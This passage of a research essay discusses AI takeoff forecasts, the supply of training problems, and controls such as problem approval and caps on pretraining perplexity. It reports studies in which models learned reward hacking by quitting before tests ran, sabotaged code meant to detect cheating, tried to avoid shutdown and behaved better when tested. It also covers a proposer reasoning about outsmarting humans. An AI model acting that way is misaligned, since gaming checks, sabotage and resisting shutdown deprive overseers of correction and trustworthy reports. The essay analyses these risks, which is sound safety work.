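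Past growth can be used to estimate b roughly. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, b is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given ability takes less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has been tripling every year, and they list two estimates for efficiency. If efficiency has also been tripling every year, b would be about 1. If it has been growing tenfold, b would be about 0.48 (log 3 / log 10). The value of 0.5 used here fits only the faster estimate. If b is 1, f would have to be 2 before growth accelerated, meaning that an AI twice as able would have to bring four times as many problems.

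The value of f probably varies by field. It may be near 1 for software repair, where AI agents already build environments cheaply, and closer to zero for tasks that human experts have to write and grade. For famous mathematical conjectures, it may be below zero for a while, because better models solve them faster than mathematicians agree on new ones. Making problems also takes computing power, as in the contest between KataGo and its attackers, so f will be lower if hardware is fixed than if it grows.

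With the harmonic mean and fixed computing power, f matters much less in the long run, because research output can never exceed three times its starting level, no matter how much labor or how many problems there are. Growth could then accelerate indefinitely only if b were below zero, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* calls that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

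### What takeoff models leave out

Most published models of takeoff have no separate place for training problems.

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* starts from the point where AI can fully automate AI research. What happens next depends on how much automation speeds up software progress at first, how quickly returns to research diminish, how far software is from its limits, and how much parallel workers get in each other's way. Earlier models by Davidson also covered hardware research, spending on chips and partial automation.

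*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. Neither can replace the other. If AI could do half the tasks at unlimited speed and people concentrated on the rest, research would go at most about six times faster, given the elasticity of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses. If AI could do every task but very slowly, a fixed supply of chips divided among all the tasks would do too little on each to help much.

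In Tadepalli's model, an explosion happens only if the returns to both capability and efficiency exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than everything else combined. The model leaves out computing power for training and experiments. It could include posing research questions among the tasks that only people can do, but it has no way to represent training exercises.

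The AI Futures Project originally based its forecasts on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In its model, research taste is important, and computing power for experiments becomes a tighter limit once coding is fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August 2026, even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

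Their November update estimates when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. Extending reported gains in labor gives mid-2028. These trends can continue only if the existing sources of problems keep up. A model with excellent research taste would have research questions to work on but could still lack exercises to learn from.

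The model by Cunningham and colleagues comes closest to including problem supply, because training exercises would count toward its data input. They cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of pretraining text gave a one-time gain, but that developers could keep expanding the data for later training, partly by having AI design RL environments. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, also counts data as a separate input, but says that AI's help with research doesn't directly provide more of it. In the notation above, Linch sets f to zero for data, while Cunningham and colleagues allow a higher value.

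In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether the whole loop was strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by 15 percent. The gain had been about 9 percent per point since early 2025, and they expected it to rise. Lifland and colleagues think it has been rising recently.

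| Model | What can limit progress | Training problems |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Harder ideas, limits to software, crowded research | No separate input |
| *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* | Harder ideas, computing power for experiments | No separate input |
| Tadepalli | The slower of capability and efficiency | No separate input |
| Lifland and colleagues | Coding, research taste, computing power for experiments | No separate input |
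| Cunningham and colleagues | Labor, data, several kinds of computing power | Part of data |

A forecast that leaves out the supply of problems could be too fast or too slow. Modelers estimate diminishing returns from years in which companies' staff and supply of problems both grew. Those estimates are too optimistic if AI now multiplies the labor but not the problems, and too pessimistic if AI also makes problems much faster than people did. A company could test this by giving successive models the same chips and human experts, then counting how many usable new problems each model helps to produce. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates even of how much AI companies spend on data.

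### Fast in some fields, slow in others

If f is high only where software can check the answers, takeoff could be very uneven. Suppose two fields start at the same pace, each with its own feedback loop, but f is 1 in the first and zero in the second. By the time ability in the first has doubled ten times, ability in the second has doubled almost five times, leaving a gap of more than thirtyfold.

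Real fields share models and researchers, which should narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy, and their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the narrow ones. So a shortage of exercises in law or medicine would not stop this acceleration, as long as there were enough for AI research. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, while messier fields moved slowly.

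The slower fields could catch up suddenly. An AI that was good only at improving algorithms might find one that learns from far fewer examples. A hundred expert-written exercises might then teach a model what used to take ten thousand, so optimization power would relieve the shortage of problems without anyone writing more.

### A stall

Progress could also speed up for a year or two and then slow down, because AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For example, if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, an AI can at most double the program's speed by using the chip more fully. Once the AI has made such improvements, further progress depends on the parts it can't improve.

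Under the harmonic mean, a shortage of problems could cancel out a large gain in labor. If labor rose tenfold but used up half the supply of good problems, research would go about 3 percent slower than at the start. Lambert expects a milder effect, in which progress continues but does not explode. He cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress gets harder as we learn more about intelligence.

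A stall might not last, because better models earn money that companies can spend on chips, experts and environments. Progress would then depend partly on how quickly companies could hire and check the work of people who can pose good problems, so takeoff would probably take years, not months. METR's finding is evidence against a stall having begun by October 2026, although a growth spurt would look the same at first.

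### No slowdown

Patel argues that AI research has plenty of the kind of problem AI is already good at. AI companies can use a method without knowing why it works, whereas mathematicians also want to understand their results. Trying thousands of ideas in turn would therefore be much more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

He gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, a technique that lets a model draw on distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A persistent AI that combined known ideas might find more missed opportunities like this. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem without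 that ability.

If Patel is right, AI research needs few questions of the kind Ord has in mind, and good taste matters less than effort. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an explosion that produces such AI before 2029 above 50 percent. Ege Erdil, who argued in 2025 that companies should pay more for training tasks, puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

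Patel's case is strongest for ideas that a small experiment can test. An AI can pose a question, check the answer and move on with little computing power, and a single good idea makes up for many bad ones. Other ideas need a large training run to test, which may take weeks on thousands of chips. If most of the remaining progress depends on ideas like these, more questions won't prevent a slowdown unless computing power grows too.

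## What problem supply implies for human control

If AI systems need a steady supply of new problems, people might control the systems by controlling the supply. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model improves by practicing on problems it can't yet solve reliably.
2. It uses those problems up, so further progress requires new ones.
3. Whoever approves the new ones can allow exercises in drug design, say, and refuse exercises in breaking into computers.
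4. The same people can release new exercises slowly enough to examine the model between batches.

Some evidence suggests that AI models improve at the kinds of problems they are trained on. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to use for training models to choose a research direction.

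But practice in one area can also improve skills in another. Absolute Zero's coding model got much better at mathematics by practicing only on code, so anyone approving its exercises would have allowed that improvement without seeing a single mathematics problem. A ban on intrusion exercises might fail in the same way, because a model that practices finding bugs to fix them also learns to find bugs it could exploit.

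How people can control the speed of AI self-improvement depends on whether problems or optimization power is scarce. In BroRL, a model that had stopped improving started improving again with the same families of tasks, just by making more attempts at each problem. Where optimization is the bottleneck, withholding new problems won't slow a model much.

### Approving games instead of moves

Reading Alibaba's 807,693 software tasks at ten minutes each would take one person about 67 working years, so nobody could read every exercise. Schaul proposes reviewing whole language games instead. He defines a language game as a set of rules for an exchange between players that ends with a score for each player, such as a debate with a judge. A "meta-critic" decides which games the model should play, but doesn't have to judge every move.

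This demands less precision, because no game has to match the designers' wishes perfectly as long as its overall effect is good. The critic can also judge a game after the model has played it for a while, and Schaul thinks it may be much easier to spot bad behavior then than to design games that prevent it. For real systems, he suggests showing the designers a description of each game, how often the model plays it and how quickly it is learning, so that they can adjust the mix of games.

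Suppose a negotiation game teaches a model to strike better deals, but the model also starts lying in other tasks. The designers could drop the game and restore a copy of the model from before it played, but only if somebody notices the lying and traces it to the game. If 200 games each make the model slightly more dishonest, every game might pass review.

### Compared with limits on computing power

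Most proposals to slow AI from outside a company concern computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that it is a good target for regulation because governments can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because few companies make the chips. Training problems lack most of these advantages.

| | Computing power | Training problems |
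|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large data centers need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity | A million exercises fit on ordinary disks inside a company |
| Counting | Chips and calculations have standard units | There is no agreed unit, and near-duplicates inflate any count |
| Copying | Someone has to manufacture every extra chip | Anyone who has the files can copy them at almost no cost |
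| What a limit affects | All abilities together | Particular abilities, though skills spread |

Only the last row of the table favors limiting problems. Limits on computing power and on problems both weaken as methods improve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. Training methods that let models learn more from each problem would likewise weaken a limit on problems. Requiring approval for problems therefore looks more useful as a company's internal control, or as a tool for auditors with access to the training data, than as a rule for outsiders to enforce from a distance.

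### When the model writes the problems

The argument assumes that the problems come from people, or at least from systems that people can check. Once a model writes the problems, the reward for proposing them largely determines what it learns next. Schaul writes that letting an agent choose its own games could bring large gains but adds risks of collapse or misalignment. If the agent also invents the games, the outer process no longer has a well-defined score. He considers it an open question whether a substitute such as learning progress would preserve alignment.

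People can still choose the proposer's targets and reward. In their Lean experiments, Bailey and colleagues picked the target theorems and wrote the guide's instructions. Without the guide, the proposer drifted into long chains of "or", which the researchers could see by reading the theorems. A reviewer might miss a similar drift in problems too hard for her to understand.

In the Absolute Zero paper, Zhao and colleagues describe a more troubling case, which they call an "uh-oh moment". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was devising a deliberately confusing programming task, and it wrote in its reasoning that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" (quoted by Yu and colleagues).

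This is weak evidence of a plan. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed more often, so training rewarded something close to outsmarting another machine, and language models are trained on plenty of melodramatic fiction. A better reason for concern is that neither the Python check nor the reward took the reasoning into account, so a proposer with hostile reasoning would have received the same reward as one without it. Yu and colleagues warn that later rounds could reinforce such reasoning, but they don't show this happening.

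Yu and colleagues also consider attacks from outside. A corrupted problem can do lasting damage if the system keeps replaying it, and an attacker could manipulate the judge instead of the problems. They propose recording where every item came from, scoring random samples a second time, and withholding a batch if the two sets of scores differ too much. Nobody would have to read every problem, but the second evaluator would have to be trustworthy. They haven't tested the proposal.

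### Novelty and predictability

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), by Adrien Ecoffet and two of POET's co-creators, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, argues that open-ended systems pose a safety problem of their own, which is whether people can control their creativity predictably without destroying it. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, for example, the researchers could hardly have forbidden the seekers to ride on boxes, because they hadn't imagined it. They could have removed the boxes, but that would also have stopped the hiders from building shelters with them.

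Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness contains the same conflict, because it requires a system to keep producing items that are harder to predict. A reviewer who approves only tasks with predictable effects will therefore tend to reject the newest ones. The definition also requires the items to be learnable, which is more encouraging because a reviewer can get better at predicting them by studying earlier ones. But the reviewer has to keep studying for as long as the system runs, and people may study more slowly than the system produces new items.

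Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* that a system that keeps changing is hard to keep aligned as well as hard to predict. A safety test describes the system as it was when tested. If the system then writes itself new problems and learns from them, the result may no longer apply.

### What flawed scoring teaches

Reviewers also have to approve the scoring, which may be harder to get right than the task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding exercise. One solves it, and another makes the program quit before the tests run, which a badly written scorer counts as a pass. GRPO gives both attempts the same positive score, so training encourages the trick as strongly as the solution. The trick may also work on every other exercise with the same scorer, whereas the solution mostly helps with similar problems.

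Selecting tasks for difficulty can increase the share that are flawed. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 generated tasks have a flaw that the model exploits in 5 percent of its attempts. The model can sometimes solve 980 of the others without exploiting a flaw, and it can't solve the rest. A developer who keeps every task with at least one success in 64 attempts will keep nearly all of the 980 and about 193 of the flawed ones, raising the flawed share from 2 percent to 16 percent. These flawed tasks look like ideal exercises, hard but learnable. A company that sends only never-solved tasks to a second expert would miss them.

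Two experiments from 2025 suggest that cheating can spread beyond the tasks where a model learned it, so the damage may not be confined to those tasks. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate more than a thousand harmless examples of gaming a score, in tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. The models went on to game scores in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. After this training, GPT-4.1 also gave some alarming answers to unrelated questions and in some cases tried to avoid being shut down.

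MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to real training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model about several ways to cheat, then trained it with RL in coding environments that Anthropic had used and where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and its other behavior got worse at about the same time. When asked to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversation, but not when it acted as an agent.

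When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but mostly didn't become worse in other ways. So the harm seems to come partly from the model learning that it does forbidden things. The experiment can't show how often cheating causes this harm in normal training, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the cheats and picked environments vulnerable to them.

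Judge models have flaws of their own. In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without a rubric, average accuracy ranged from 36 to 54 percent, about what guessing between two answers would give. With a rubric, it ranged from 64 to 84 percent, so even the best judge was wrong about one time in six. A model in training would have many thousands of chances to hit on those errors.

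If automation produces ten times as many environments with the same proportion of flaws, there will be ten times as many flaws to find and fix. Agents that are better at building environments may reduce that proportion. But as the exercises without flaws get harder, each remaining flaw accounts for a larger share of the model's successes.

### Evaluators run short of problems too

Schaul's designers need to see how each game is changing the model, which requires tests the model can still fail. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release.

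Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses MMLU, a quiz on subjects from history to law, to illustrate the usual course of a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no honest score can go much above 93 percent. Differences between the best models are now so small that they may be noise. A test set stops being useful for the same reason as a training set, since a problem that every model solves can't be used to tell which model is better.

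METR instead measures how long people take to complete each task, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This estimate requires some tasks that the model fails. When Claude Opus 4.6 began solving the longest tasks in early 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate's range as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours.

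Longer tasks would fix this, but somebody has to time people doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, which implies paying specialists over $300 an hour.

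METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, but Kinniment and colleagues still report that measurement is getting harder. Tasks outside METR's set have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. The tasks were barely hard enough to find the model's limit, so the estimate ranges from eight minutes to an hour.

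Models haven't yet relieved this shortage. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The newest models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Quality matters more for evaluations than for training exercises, because a mediocre evaluation can lead people to trust a dangerous model, not just waste a little computing power. Evaluation tasks also have to stay out of training, so evaluators can't reuse the developers' exercises. Even a good task may mislead, because models typically know when someone is testing them and behave better when they do, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

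Some tests stay useful longer because their scores have no obvious ceiling. Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code is an example, but it measures a single skill, and a high score is little evidence of whether a model is honest. Developers could have plenty of exercises to train on while the people approving those exercises lacked ways to see their effects.

### A cap on text prediction

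In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that doesn't require a supply of new test tasks. It uses the loss from pretraining, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −log p

perplexity = e^loss

with natural logarithms. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Companies would agree on limits from perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross each one until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

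Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes the proposal and wants to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but points out that loss doesn't account for RL. Lorica (2026) summarizes his objection in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: a cap would give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

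A cap on pretraining loss could miss large differences in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, adds that GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than either but scored only 137. A cap set between the two levels of loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

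In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap would slow progress, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap left RL and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve.

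Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the cap anyway, though they would prefer other ways of slowing down. They note that a company could cheat, for example with a capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero and so has infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also store up better algorithms and use them all at once when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

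Later training depends on problems, so a cap would probably make companies rely more on environments and on the models that help build them. Companies would want more problems sooner and would have less time to look for flaws in the scoring. But approval of problems would also become a more effective control, since more of the remaining progress would depend on them. Larsen and colleagues already want auditors to read the algorithms and data used in pretraining. The same auditors could inspect the training environments, including their scorers and the rewards given to any model that writes the problems.
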